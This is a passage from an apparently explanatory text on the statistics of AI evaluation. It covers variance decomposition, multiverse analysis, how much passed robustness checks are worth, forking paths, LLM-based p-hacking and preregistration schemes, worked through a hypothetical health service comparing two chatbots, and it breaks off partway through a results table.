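When results vary widely, variance decomposition can show which choices cause the spread by dividing it into a share for each choice and each interaction. In the two-by-two example, A's lead averages 5.25 points with the original wording and 1.5 with the new wording. It averages 5.5 points with the first judge and 1.25 with the second. The squared deviations of the four leads from their overall average of 3.375 add up to 39.7. Wording accounts for 14.1 of this (35%), the judge for 18.1 (46%) and the interaction for 7.6 (19%).

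These shares can be misleading. The interaction has the smallest share, but B would not be ahead without it. The share for wording reflects an average over both judges. The new wording lowers A's lead by 3.75 points on average, but by only 1 point with the first judge.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* applied this approach to a safety benchmark, using three judge models and 141 replies from four models. It estimated how much each source contributes to the variance of the average safety score.

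| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between replies in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular replies | 16.7% |
| Interaction of judge and prompt wording | 12.4% |
| Prompt wording alone | Under 0.5% |

The last two rows show how checks that vary one choice at a time can mislead. The wording of the prompt hardly mattered when averaged over the judges, but it affected different judges differently. Three judges are too few to estimate the first figure precisely, but the broad conclusion seems safe because the judge-related sources accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance whichever judge the analysis left out.

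The same estimates can help an evaluator to plan a larger study. In simplified form, with *n* questions, *v* prompt wordings and *m* judges,

variance of the average score ≈ *Q*/*n* + *P*/*v* + *J*/*m* + *PJ*/(*vm*)

Here *Q*, *P* and *J* are the variances due to questions, prompts and judges, and *PJ* is the variance due to the interaction of prompts and judges. Extra questions reduce only the first term. A study with one judge and 10,000 questions can therefore report a very narrow interval around a score that would have been different with another judge. This is a problem if the estimand is the score that any comparable judge would give. If the health service will always use the same judges, an interval that includes the variation between judges is too wide.

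For the safety benchmark, the study projected that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repeats of everything would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the standard error by only a further 5%. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, which needs no judge, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance and everything involving prompts only 2.7%, so the money was better spent on more questions. Because these shares differ so much between benchmarks, an evaluator needs to estimate them with a small pilot instead of taking them from another study.

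The share of variation that a choice explains also depends on the total it is measured against. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the scaffold only 0.5%, even though map-reduce lowered the safety rate by 7.3 points. The scaffold's share is small because the total is the variance of individual replies, each either safe or unsafe. About 74% of replies were safe, so that variance is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The four set-ups had safety rates of 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%, and the variance of those rates is only about 0.0009, roughly half a percent of 0.19. A choice can therefore explain almost none of the variation between replies and still matter a great deal, as it does here to anyone deciding whether to use map-reduce.

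### What a 90% majority means

A leads in 162 of the health service's 180 specifications, or 90%. Many readers would mistake this for a roughly 90% chance that A is better. Rohrer and colleagues call this error an "illusion of probability", a term they take from a survey of ways to plot multiverses. The percentage depends on how many options of each kind the evaluator happened to include, so it can change even if the chatbots don't. B leads only when the new wording is paired with the second judge, which is one of the ten pairings of wording and judge. With only two wordings, that pairing would be one of four, and A's share would fall to 75%. With ten wordings, it would be one of twenty, and A's share would rise to 95%.

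The survey recommends a stricter reading, in which any result that occurs under a justified specification is a possible answer. On this view, the health service should say that B might be better and under which conditions. Rohrer and colleagues accept the logic but doubt many researchers will like this reading, since it rarely leads to a firm conclusion. It also makes the quality of the list of specifications critical, because a single bad one can widen the range of possible answers.

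Bad specifications can also hide a real effect. Suppose the health service adds three crude graders, each of which accepts 60% of right replies and 40% of wrong ones. Each would shrink a true lead of 6 points to 1.2 (6 × 0.2). With three crude graders and two good ones, 60% of the specifications would show a lead of about 1.2 points, and the median would fall to around that level. A reader might conclude that the chatbots are nearly equal, when the median is low only because most of the graders are poor. Specifications that discard a lot of data cause a similar problem, because fewer of them produce significant results.

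One remedy is to put options of doubtful quality into a separate multiverse. Rohrer and colleagues discuss such a proposal but caution that researchers will often be unsure which options are equivalent, and that those who have already seen the results may decide in whichever way suits them.

**Different questions in one curve.** *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let a number seen earlier pull later estimates towards it. The test had 2,430 specifications, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable estimate, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. An anchoring index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below 0, where estimates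 moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

A researcher could therefore select three models from different companies that all show human-like anchoring and present their agreement as a robustness check. Vaccaro calls this an "illusion of robustness", and it is a real danger when each extra run costs almost nothing. The range is much less informative about how uncertain we should be about a particular model. Two models may really differ in their susceptibility to anchoring, and a distant anchor may really work differently from a near one, so varying the model or the anchor changes the estimand. Of the six choices, only the outlier rule and perhaps the system prompt are arbitrary in the way that choosing between two equally good judges is. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether language models are prone to anchoring.

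Rohrer and colleagues describe a similar dispute in social science. A published multiverse analysis had found that results varied enormously. A critic reanalysed the data using one clear estimand, which left many of the specifications unjustified, and those specifications had produced much of the variation. But Rohrer and colleagues think mixed estimands are acceptable when the purpose is criticism. If a paper claims only that "language models show anchoring", its author could have tested any of Vaccaro's combinations, so it is fair to show the results of the others.

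The author still chooses which options go on the list. In 2019, Orben and Przybylski used specification curves on three large data sets and concluded that the link between teenagers' use of digital technology and their well-being is small. Twenge and colleagues disagreed with some of the choices, ran their own curve on the same data, and found a substantial negative link for girls who use social media. The results differ partly because girls' use of social media is a narrower topic than all teenagers' use of technology. But even thousands of specifications won't persuade a reader who rejects the list. An evaluator can give a reason for each option, fix the list in advance, and publish the saved replies, so that critics can delete the options they reject and check the remaining results.

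Fogliato and colleagues suggest that a gap between two systems should probably not decide which one to release if it is smaller than the shift caused by reasonable changes in the measurement. The health service can apply this standard without treating the 90% as a probability. A's 6-point lead is smaller than the 8-point swing from changing the wording and the judge together, so the lead alone is a weak reason to choose A until somebody has settled which judge to trust.

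### Running a sample of the combinations

The number of specifications multiplies with each new choice, so running a full multiverse soon becomes impractical. Linde and colleagues recommend drawing combinations at random when there are too many to run. If the health service drew 30 of its 180, it would estimate A's share of wins with a standard error of about 5 points and have only a 3% chance of missing all 18 specifications in which B leads. Random sampling is much worse at finding isolated problems. If B led in just one specification, a sample of 30 would miss it five times out of six.

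How much sampling reduces the number of replies needed depends on which choices require new ones. Each of the ten sets of replies serves 18 specifications, so a random sample of 30 specifications would still need nearly all ten sets, and the health service would have to generate almost as many replies as before. If it instead varied five prompts, four temperatures, three token limits and three sets of tools, there would also be 180 combinations, but each would need its own 400 replies from the two chatbots. A sample of 30 would then reduce the total from 72,000 replies to 12,000.

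Linde and colleagues also describe a "mini-multiverse", in which researchers run only the combinations they consider most important. On a small budget, this can be better than running a random sample, because it concentrates on the choices most likely to matter. But researchers could pick combinations that favour the result they want, so Linde and colleagues advise preregistering the selection.

A pilot can guide which choices to vary. In *Hidden Measurement Error*, a pilot with 30 MMLU questions showed that most of the variance came from differences between questions. The plan was therefore to add questions first and, once all 200 available questions were used, to spread the remaining budget over different prompt wordings. At larger budgets, this plan had about half the error of one that used a single prompt and had run out of new questions.

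## How the timing of a check affects its credibility

An evaluator who can't run every specification must choose which to run, either before or after seeing the results. Running the same code on the same replies gives the same answer either way, but a reader can learn much more from a pass if the evaluator chose the check in advance.

### What a passed check is worth

A passed check supports a finding to the extent that a false finding would probably have failed it and the evaluator would have reported the failure. Suppose the health service runs several independent checks on its finding that A is more accurate than B. A true finding would pass each check 90% of the time, and a false one 50% of the time.

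The service names three checks in advance, runs them and reports that all three passed. The probability of this report is 0.9³ = 0.729 if the finding is true and 0.5³ = 0.125 if it is false, so the report is about 5.8 times as likely if the finding is true. For a reader who started with even odds, the finding is now about 85% likely to be true.

Now suppose the service runs eight checks after seeing its results and reports only three that passed. A false finding passes at least three of eight checks 86% of the time, and a true one almost always does. The same report is now only about 1.17 times as likely for a true finding as for a false one, so it raises a reader's probability that the finding is true from 50% to 54%.

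| Checks run | Chance of at least three passes if the finding is false | Chance if it is true | Odds in favour of a true finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 73% | 5.8 to 1 |
| 4 | 31% | 95% | 3.0 to 1 |
| 5 | 50% | 99% | 2.0 to 1 |
| 8 | 86% | Over 99.9% | 1.17 to 1 |
| 12 | 98% | Over 99.9% | 1.02 to 1 |

Having just one extra check to choose from is enough to halve the odds. Readers usually can't tell how many checks an evaluator ran, so they have to allow for selection even when there was none. If a reader thinks it equally likely that the service planned its three checks or picked them from eight, the three passes give odds of only about 1.8 to 1. A dated plan therefore helps an honest evaluator too.

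Real checks are rarely independent. Suppose all the checks give the same result half the time and are independent otherwise, so the correlation between any two is 0.5. Three planned passes then favour a true finding by 2.6 to 1, instead of 5.8 to 1 for independent checks. If the checks always agree, three passes favour it by only 1.8 to 1, the same as one pass. Correlation also makes cherry-picking harder, because a false finding is more likely to pass too few checks to report. With a correlation of 0.5, three passes picked from eight checks favour a true finding by 1.4 to 1, slightly more than the 1.17 to 1 for independent checks.

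*Routeability Before Routing* (2026), which studies methods for choosing a language model for each prompt, repeated its comparisons on 30 splits of the data. Because the splits reuse the same prompts, the researchers don't treat agreement between them as independent replication. When they corrected for the overlap, the smallest adjusted *p*-value was 0.212, far from significant.

### Forking paths

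Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a result can be weaker than it looks even when a researcher runs a single analysis and hides nothing. This happens when different data would have led the researcher to a different analysis. A *p*-value describes what would happen across all the data sets that chance might have produced, so it is wrong if the researcher calculates it as though they would have analysed every data set in the same way.

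One of Gelman and Loken's examples is the study of fertility, religion and politics that Steegen et al. later put through a multiverse analysis. It compared days 7–14 of women's cycles with days 17–25. A similar study in the same journal and year, on whether women wear red or pink when fertile, compared days 6–14 with all other days. Both studies found significant effects. Each choice of days was defensible, and neither team had registered its choice in advance. Gelman and Loken think researchers refine a loose idea in the light of the data, and each step then seems the only sensible one. They don't accuse anyone of trying out different days.

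The health service could easily do the same. Suppose it sees that several of A's replies are unreadable, reasons that faults in its own software shouldn't count against a chatbot, and drops those questions as a check. A stays ahead. Had most of the unreadable replies come from B, the service might have reasoned that patients would have seen the same garbled text, and counted those replies as wrong. If a false finding passes each of these checks half the time, and the service always settles on one that passes when it can, the false finding passes 75% of the time. A pass is then worth 1.3 to 1 instead of 1.8 to 1, even though the service ran only one check.

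Gelman and Loken regret having used words such as "fishing" and "p-hacking" (adjusting an analysis until the result is significant). Researchers who know they did nothing of the kind may conclude that the problem doesn't affect them.

When new data are inexpensive to collect, Gelman and Loken suggest exploring freely and then repeating the study with a fixed plan. They describe a team that found a large, significant link between political attitudes and performance on a perceptual task. The team then gathered a new sample that, by its own estimate, had a 99% chance of confirming the link, and got a *p*-value of 0.59. An evaluator can follow this advice more easily than a psychologist, since another 200 questions may cost very little.

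### How easily a search succeeds

Fast, cheap experiments also make it easier to search for a wanted result. Vaccaro points out that recruiting people is slow and expensive enough to limit how many versions of an experiment a researcher tries, whereas another run with a language model takes seconds and costs pennies. The paper may never mention the versions the researcher abandoned.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such a search could produce a wrong conclusion. They collected 37 tasks in which people had labelled texts for social science, such as marking sentences in British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models label the same texts, using five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour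 ones, and counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on the human labels.

When the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses. When the human labels did show a difference, some combination made it disappear in 98.1% of cases, and some combination reversed it in 68.3%. A search restricted to the seven best models could still produce a false effect for 69.7% of the hypotheses.

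A simple robustness check would have stopped few of these searches. When Baumann and colleagues required the wrong conclusion to hold with at least two prompts for the same model, the overall success rate fell only from 96.3% to 92.8%. A paper could then present the second prompt as evidence of robustness. The rate fell more for the best models, by about 10 points to 57%.

Researchers who weren't searching for a particular result would also often make errors. With one reasonable combination chosen at random, the average error rate was between 31% and 50%, depending on the model.

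These figures also show that the combinations tend to err on the same hypotheses. Each of the seven best models produced a false effect about 27% of the time. If the roughly 35 model-prompt combinations had erred independently, a search across them would have found a false effect for nearly every hypothesis instead of 69.7%. Agreement among many combinations is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent results.

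Some of the wrong conclusions are less serious than they sound. The human labels give only an estimate, and when its *p*-value is close to 0.05, changing a few labels can move it across the threshold. In 58% to 66% of the wrong conclusions, the effect estimated from the model's labels differed significantly from the human one. In the others, the two estimates may have been similar but on opposite sides of the threshold. The models are also old, with GPT-4o among the strongest, and newer ones may label texts more accurately. But the cherry-picking figures don't depend on the human labels being perfect, because they show that a researcher could often reach either conclusion from the same texts.

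### Does stability support a finding?

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that claims drawn from simulations in which language models play the members of a society should be no stronger than the robustness audit behind them. In their view, a tentative idea needs only modest checks, a claim about why something happens needs more, and policy advice needs the most.

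In one experiment, two copies of a model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating. The model's instructions described its character either in plain prose or in a bulleted list with the same meaning. GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a list. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

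Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, cite this work among the approaches that treat stability across specifications as evidence, but argue that such stability does not safeguard against p-hacking. Researchers choose which checks to run and report, so they can select checks just as they can select results. Stability across a hand-picked set does not limit how badly the finding might do under the specifications left out. Thomas and colleagues prefer that researchers commit to an analysis before the release of the model that will run it.

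For example, a researcher who tested the two Prisoner's Dilemma formats only on DeepSeek V3.2 would see a 1-point change and could truthfully report that the simulation had passed its robustness check.

The audit procedure that Ye and colleagues propose answers much of this objection, because it requires researchers to specify the alternatives, models, number of runs and criteria before examining the results. They acknowledge that their own experiments were not preregistered audits, but this does little harm to their main result, because one large, well-measured example is enough to show that format can matter, however they found it. A claim of robustness, however, covers all the reasonable alternatives, so readers need to know how the researchers chose the ones they tested.

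The objection is also somewhat weaker if the evaluator draws specifications at random from a published list. The sample still provides no evidence about options the evaluator left off the list, so critics need to be able to add their own.

### Grades of timing

Between a check registered before data collection and one that an evaluator thought of the night before publication, there are several intermediate cases.

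| When someone chose the check | What that person could know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before data collection | Pilots and earlier studies | Misses unforeseen problems |
| After collection, before unblinding | What the replies look like, but not which chatbot wrote them | Style may give a chatbot away |
| After the results, for a stated reason | The results, and perhaps how the check will turn out | The evaluator may think mainly of helpful checks |
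| After the results, at a reviewer's request | Whatever is in the draft paper | The evaluator still settles the details |
| After publication, by outsiders | Everything the evaluator released | Critics may search for failures |

**Before data collection.** A plan made at this stage leaves the least room for selection, especially if failing a check has consequences. Zhu and Zhang gave up their main study when their LLM judge failed its stability tests, and they found no earlier work in which a failed consistency test could end a line of research. An early plan is less reassuring if a pilot had already shown how the checks would turn out.

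**Before unblinding.** The health service can hide the chatbots' names and randomly swap the order of the two replies to each question. Its staff could then decide how to treat unreadable replies without knowing which chatbot will benefit. This would have prevented the forking path described above. Reanalyses of old data are harder to blind. *Routeability Before Routing* fixed the plan for its follow-up analysis before running it on the real data, but the original study was not preregistered and the researchers already knew its results. Such a plan limits selection among the new analyses, but the old results can still influence its design.

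**After the results, for a stated reason.** *Sensitivity Analysis* (Mowbray, Manlongat and Shukla, 2022), a guide for health researchers, advises planning checks along with the study but says later ones are also valuable, because cleaning and analysing data often reveal unexpected problems. It asks researchers to explain in the methods section why each late check was needed. It also recommends calling these checks "secondary analyses", but that label is less helpful because it confuses when a check was chosen with what it tests. If the health service rescores the same replies to test the same lead, a late check can cast doubt on the finding just as an early one can.

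When a reviewer requests a check, the evaluator can't simply pick one that the result will pass, and the reviewer usually has no stake in whether it passes. But a request such as "try another judge" still leaves the evaluator to choose the judge. The evaluator can settle such details before running the check. The released files for *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026) include a preregistration for a set of reviewer-related controls, and they label a separate analysis, requested by a reviewer, as post hoc. According to the file list, the code released for the controls is a corrected version of the code recorded at the start.

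Other researchers can run checks that the evaluator never considered or preferred to avoid. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI agents do this for published studies. One agent identifies the three to six analytic choices that most threaten a paper's conclusion and looks up what its authors wrote about them. If the authors claimed that a choice made no difference, the agent reruns that check on the released data. Another agent reports how often the conclusion survived under each option. A conclusion survives if the effect keeps its direction and has a *p*-value below 0.05, a criterion with the usual weakness of pass criteria based on significance.

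Outsiders can report selectively too. In the earlier example, a true finding fails at least one of eight independent checks 57% of the time. If a critic runs all eight and reports only a failed one, the odds are 1.7 to 1 against the finding, compared with 5 to 1 when a single planned check fails. Reporting the results for every option, as the AI agents do, avoids this problem.

### The case for post hoc checks

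The value of a check depends on what it could have revealed, and an evaluator often learns what to look for only from the results. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) makes this argument using the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severity. A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. Preregistering a test doesn't make it severe, and a check added later can rule out a specific way the finding might be wrong. Despite their warnings, Gelman and Loken say they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses before looking at data.

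Some of the most useful checks in AI evaluation have come late. METR found the fault in its time-horizon measure after it had already published horizons for many systems, and Sarkar found the mismatch between code and documentation by recalculating a finished study. A plan written beforehand could have required such audits but could hardly have listed these particular faults.

A failed post hoc check can be especially informative. Evaluators who favour their own findings tend to choose checks that pass, so this bias can't explain a failure they report themselves. Suppose the health service learns only after seeing its results that some questions come from a website in A's training data, and A's lead nearly disappears without them. Although nobody planned this check, the reason for removing the questions doesn't depend on which chatbot answered them correctly, provided that the service searches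 all 200 questions for material from either chatbot's training data.

Reporting every check restores much of the credibility lost when results are reported selectively. In the example with independent checks, each pass multiplies the odds that the finding is true by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the health service runs eight checks and reports them all, the reader can update the odds on every result.

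| Passes out of eight | What the full record is worth |
|---|---|
| 8 | 110 to 1 for the finding |
| 7 | 12 to 1 for |
| 6 | 1.4 to 1 for |
| 5 | 6.6 to 1 against |
| 3 | About 540 to 1 against |

The three passes alone looked like mild support for the finding, but all eight results together are overwhelming evidence against it. Real checks overlap, so the true odds would be less extreme. The calculation is the same whether the service chose the eight checks before or after seeing its main result, provided that it couldn't predict how they would turn out. That condition is the hardest for a reader to verify. An evaluator who has studied the replies may know, without running the check, that a stricter judge would hurt A. If the evaluator then skips that check, even a complete report of the checks that were run won't reveal the problem.

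Prespecified checks can also lose some of their advantage. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) argues that a plan helps readers judge a test's severity in Mayo's sense only if it allows no departures in response to the data. Such departures, even well-meant ones, raise the rate of false positives by an unknown amount. This is a good reason to be wary of a loosely followed plan, but the increase may be small. If the health service reports the planned analysis next to the changed one, readers can see how much the departure affected the result.

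### When a prespecified check is worthless

Planning a check in advance doesn't help if its result is already certain. The health service's check that excludes the easy questions will pass whether the finding is true or false, so passing doesn't make the finding more likely to be true. Registering the check earlier or adding similar ones doesn't change this. A criterion such as "the results will be broadly similar" is nearly as bad, because the evaluator can decide afterwards what counts as similar.

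A check can also be worthless because almost everything fails it. Zhu and Zhang set thresholds that their design could not meet, so missing them revealed little about whether a better-designed study could have worked.

Weak checks are more common than impossible ones. If a false finding passes each check 85% of the time and a true one 90%, three planned passes favour the true finding by only 1.19 to 1, about as little as three passes picked from eight ordinary checks. Suppose the health service instead thinks of two much more demanding checks after seeing its results, and a true finding passes each one 90% of the time but a false finding only 10%. Even if it runs both and reports only one that passed, that pass favours a true finding by 5.2 to 1. An evaluator with time for only a few checks should first look for ones that a false finding would probably fail, then commit to them as early as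 possible.

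## Preregistering checks for an AI evaluation

An evaluator can commit to checks by preregistering them, which means filing a plan of the hypotheses, methods and analyses with a registry before collecting any data. The registry keeps a dated copy. Medical researchers have done this for decades, and ClinicalTrials.gov, an American registry that opened in 2000, holds more than half a million entries. In AI the practice is mostly voluntary. *Reproducibility* (2025) points out that AI research venues did not require it. Some reporting schemes now ask about it, including *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which asks whether developers filed a public, dated plan before they finished building an evaluation.

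### What a date proves

Researchers register a clinical trial before the patients' outcomes exist, but a released chatbot can be tested before the plan is registered. The health service could put its 200 questions to A and B under 15 wordings, then register the wording that favoured A most. With the run-to-run variation assumed earlier, the best of the 15 would typically put A ahead by about 4 points even if the chatbots were equally good on these questions and the wording made no difference. At an ordinary temperature, the registered run would lose most of this lead because the random variation would be different. At temperature zero, many of the replies would be unchanged, so the registered run would largely repeat the earlier one. The plan's registration date, though genuine, would be very weak evidence that the wording was chosen before anyone had seen results.

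Two papers describe ways to make it hard to change a plan unnoticed, but neither method can reveal an earlier run that the evaluator kept private. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, stored each plan with a hash, a code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and set up software to reject any edited plan that didn't match its hash. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes logs that record which version of the code produced the results, so outsiders can check that the rules came first.

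### What goes into the plan

Vaccaro offers a preregistration template for experiments with AI agents. Besides a hypothesis and a statistical test, researchers specify the exact version of each model ("gpt-4-0125-preview", not "GPT-4"), its settings, its token limit and the date of access. They include every prompt in full, because a summary would hide small differences in wording. If a language model grades the replies, they also specify its version, its instructions and what they will do if it refuses to grade a reply.

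The template also has researchers report how many prompts they have already tried, which models they have tested and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Trying 15 prompts before choosing one is often legitimate, but readers need to know about it because the evaluator may have picked the prompt that gave the expected result.

The plan needs to include rules for handling refused, empty and unreadable replies because these rules can reverse a result. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same medical problems, worded as questions from patients and from doctors, and scored how much essential information each reply omitted. GPT-5.2 returned no text for 33% of the doctors' questions, nearly always because it had reached its token limit, but it always returned text to patients. If empty replies count as complete omissions, GPT-5.2 withheld more from doctors than from patients.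 If they are excluded, as the registered plan required, it withheld more from patients, as the other five models did. Readers can still dispute a registered rule, since a doctor who receives an empty reply has received no help.

Vaccaro's main requirement for sensitivity analyses is that researchers list every variant of the prompts, models and ranges of settings in advance and report all the results. The plan also includes the method for combining the results.

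A plan can leave some decisions for later if it sets the rules for making them. In one of Vaccaro's examples, if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, the researchers will give the model 500 more tokens of context, and if it is above 90%, they will switch to harder questions from a reserve set. Finally, researchers sign a statement that they have not begun collecting data. Vaccaro acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee honesty, but it makes a false claim more damaging to the person who signed it.

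### Is it worth registering something so cheap?

Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. Vaccaro replies that registration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because researchers can easily search for the result they want. Researchers can also reanalyse published studies endlessly at little cost, yet registries for such reviews have wide support. This reply shows that cheap experiments need some safeguard, but not that a date stamp is enough, since a researcher can easily register after finishing the search.

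A related objection is that researchers can explore widely and then register only the version that worked. Vaccaro's answer is to ask for the history of pilot tests, which helps most with honest people. A careful evaluator who is asked will count the prompts and report them, but might not have thought to mention them otherwise. A dishonest one can leave runs out of the history as easily as out of the paper. Vaccaro accepts that people can lie but argues that a public record at least makes lying riskier, especially if they also have to share their raw outputs.

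Vaccaro concedes more to critics who say that any single registered specification is arbitrary. The remedy is to register a whole multiverse of specifications, along with a rule for summarising the results. This is a good answer, but the choice of summary matters. Across the health service's 180 specifications, A leads on the median and B in the worst case, so a plan that lists all 180 without naming a summary doesn't determine which one comes out ahead.

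Publishing the code lets anyone rerun a study, and some machine-learning researchers think that is enough. But Vaccaro seems right that the code reproduces only the final version and doesn't reveal the prompts and models that the researchers abandoned. Vaccaro also argues that busy reviewers won't test the alternatives themselves. That argument is getting weaker now that AI agents can rerun published analyses with different choices, but an agent that finds a fragile result still can't tell how many versions the original researchers tried.

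### Registering before the model exists

Thomas and colleagues propose a way to make registration convincing, as it is for trials. Researchers develop their method on current models, register it with a list of eligible future models, and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. Nobody outside the developer can have tested the method on that model beforehand. The eligibility rules need to be precise enough for a stranger to apply them to any new release. They can include a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score and a limit on invalid outputs.

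Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no true effect to find. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, as written by a person or by AI. The researchers counted a false result when at least 3% of the labels were "AI". In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. In the full collection, the second day had fewer calories in half the pairs, so they counted a false result when a model chose it at least 53% of the time. They ran 11 configurations, which differed in prompt, settings and batching, on 20 models in order of release.

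In the review task, 17 of 23 false results did not recur on the next model that gave valid output, and in the diet task, 32 of 44 did not. Thomas and colleagues registered their experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Six of the seven false results on the model before it, GPT-5.4, did not recur. GPT-5.4 came out too late for the plan's list of pilot models, but the last model on that list had five false results, and none of them recurred on Grok 4.20. For someone who registered on a random day in the study period, the median wait for a new model would have been about 10 days.

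The protocol also has to detect true effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diet data to create real differences, the next model detected them about as often as a repeat measurement with the same model did. They also considered whether researchers could wait for a newer model without registering anything. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result with at least one configuration, so researchers who only waited would still have ample opportunity to search for one.

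### How much was chance?

A model can easily reach the 53% threshold in the diet task by luck. If its 100 answers were independent and it had an even chance of choosing the second day each time, it would reach 53% in about 31% of runs. If results on one model were unrelated to results on the next, about 69% of the false results would therefore fail to recur, compared with the 73% observed.

The 69% is only a rough benchmark, because the answers were not independent coin tosses. All the models read the same 100 pairs, and the second day was lower in calories in 49 of them. A model that estimated calories perfectly would choose the second day 49 times under every configuration and never reach the threshold. Some models also gave fewer than 100 valid answers, and several configurations shared the same prompt text. In practice, 24% rather than 31% of all the results in the diet task reached 53%.

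The published results allow a better comparison, between configurations that gave a false result on one model and those that did not.

| Task | False results that could carry over | Next model also false after a false result | Next model false after no false result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 6 of 23 (26%) | 16 of 163 (10%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 12 of 44 (27%) | 31 of 129 (24%) |

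In the diet task, a false result on one model hardly changed the chance of a false result on the next. Most of the 44 were probably due to chance, and there was little real manipulation for the protocol to stop. Thomas and colleagues chose the low threshold to detect small shifts, and they note that a test on 100 answers would need 59% for statistical significance, which only 2 of the 44 reached.

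Filtering out lucky results is still useful, but testing the same model on 100 new pairs of diaries could have done that too. The review task gives better evidence that testing a new model adds something new data would not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 11% to 13% of reviews as AI-written when it read them in batches of ten, but none when it read them one at a time. That difference would probably have reappeared with new reviews, but the next models to give valid output labelled none of the batched reviews as AI-written. However, models can share quirks, and four of the six false results that carried over between models in this task involved batches.

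About a quarter of the false results survived in each task. A researcher who uses the protocol therefore still needs an ordinary significance test, or a threshold that results rarely reach by chance.

Changing the model can also change the question being studied. Thomas and colleagues use models as instruments for labelling texts, and one good instrument can often replace another. The health service wants to know about A and B, so it can't test their successors instead, but it could apply the protocol to the judge. It would save the chatbots' replies, register the grading instructions and a list of eligible judge models, and then grade all the replies with the first eligible model released after registration. The estimand stays the same if the service would accept the marks of any competent judge.

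### A plan with consequences

*Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a plan to test three existing open models on new problems. The study, which has no results yet, will compare how accurately and efficiently the models solve the problems when the languages of the question, the reasoning and the answer vary. Software will generate the problems from a number that a public randomness service publishes only after the researchers have frozen the plan. The researchers can use other problems from the same generator to learn which set-ups suit a model, but they can't pick a set-up because it happens to do well on the final problems. The health service could get similar protection by registering its plan and then using questions that patients send in the following month.

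The protocol also specifies what happens if certain checks fail. Zhu and Wang will recalculate their average result seven times, each time leaving out one of the three models or one of the four problem types. They provisionally set the smallest difference in accuracy that matters at 2 percentage points.

| Result of the seven checks | Consequence for a claim about direction |
|---|---|
| All keep the same direction, and no interval supports a material opposite effect | The claim counts as stable |
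| Some cross zero, but by less than the smallest difference that matters | The claim becomes an average effect that varies between groups |
| Any reverses by more than that | The researchers withdraw the claim |

A preregistration that states what happens if a check fails is much more informative than a promise to "check robustness", because readers know the consequences before anyone knows the result. The original estimate stays in the paper whatever happens, and a favourable subgroup found later can't restore the claim. The word "support" is still ambiguous, since an interval could "support" an opposite effect if it includes one, or only if it lies entirely on that side of zero. A small study would fail the first version far more often.

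The list of robustness checks also includes testing other kinds of model, using public benchmarks and letting the model choose its reasoning language. By Morris and colleagues' test, these are secondary analyses because they examine different systems, questions or instructions. Zhu and Wang sensibly report the public benchmark results separately and don't let them overturn the main result.

### Registered checks that disagree

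*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared two ways for a model to answer 13 questions about 24 research papers. In the first, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds relevant passages and the model answers from them. In the second, a model turns the papers into a wiki beforehand, and an agent browses it to answer each question. Two LLM judges scored the answers from 1 to 10 and were not told which system wrote them.

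Cochran predicted that the wiki would score at least 2 points higher both for connecting findings across papers and for organising the answer. Under the plan, the prediction would count as supported if both leads reached 2 points, and as weakly supported if both were positive but at least one fell short. With the first judge alone, the lead for organisation was exactly 2 points. But the plan required averaging the two judges' scores if they differed by more than 2 points on any answer. They did, and averaging reduced the lead to 1.6, so the prediction was only weakly supported. Without the averaging rule, Cochran could have used only the first judge's scores and reported full support.

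The plan included two robustness checks. The bootstrap redraws the questions many times to measure how much the average varies. The Bayesian check assumes that large differences are less likely than small ones and calculates the probability that the true difference meets the threshold. Cochran set 95% as the minimum probability for strong support.

| Prediction | Judge | Average difference | Bootstrap 95% interval | Bayesian probability |
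|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki at least 2 points better at connecting papers | First | 6.3 | 3.5 to 8.5 | 94% |
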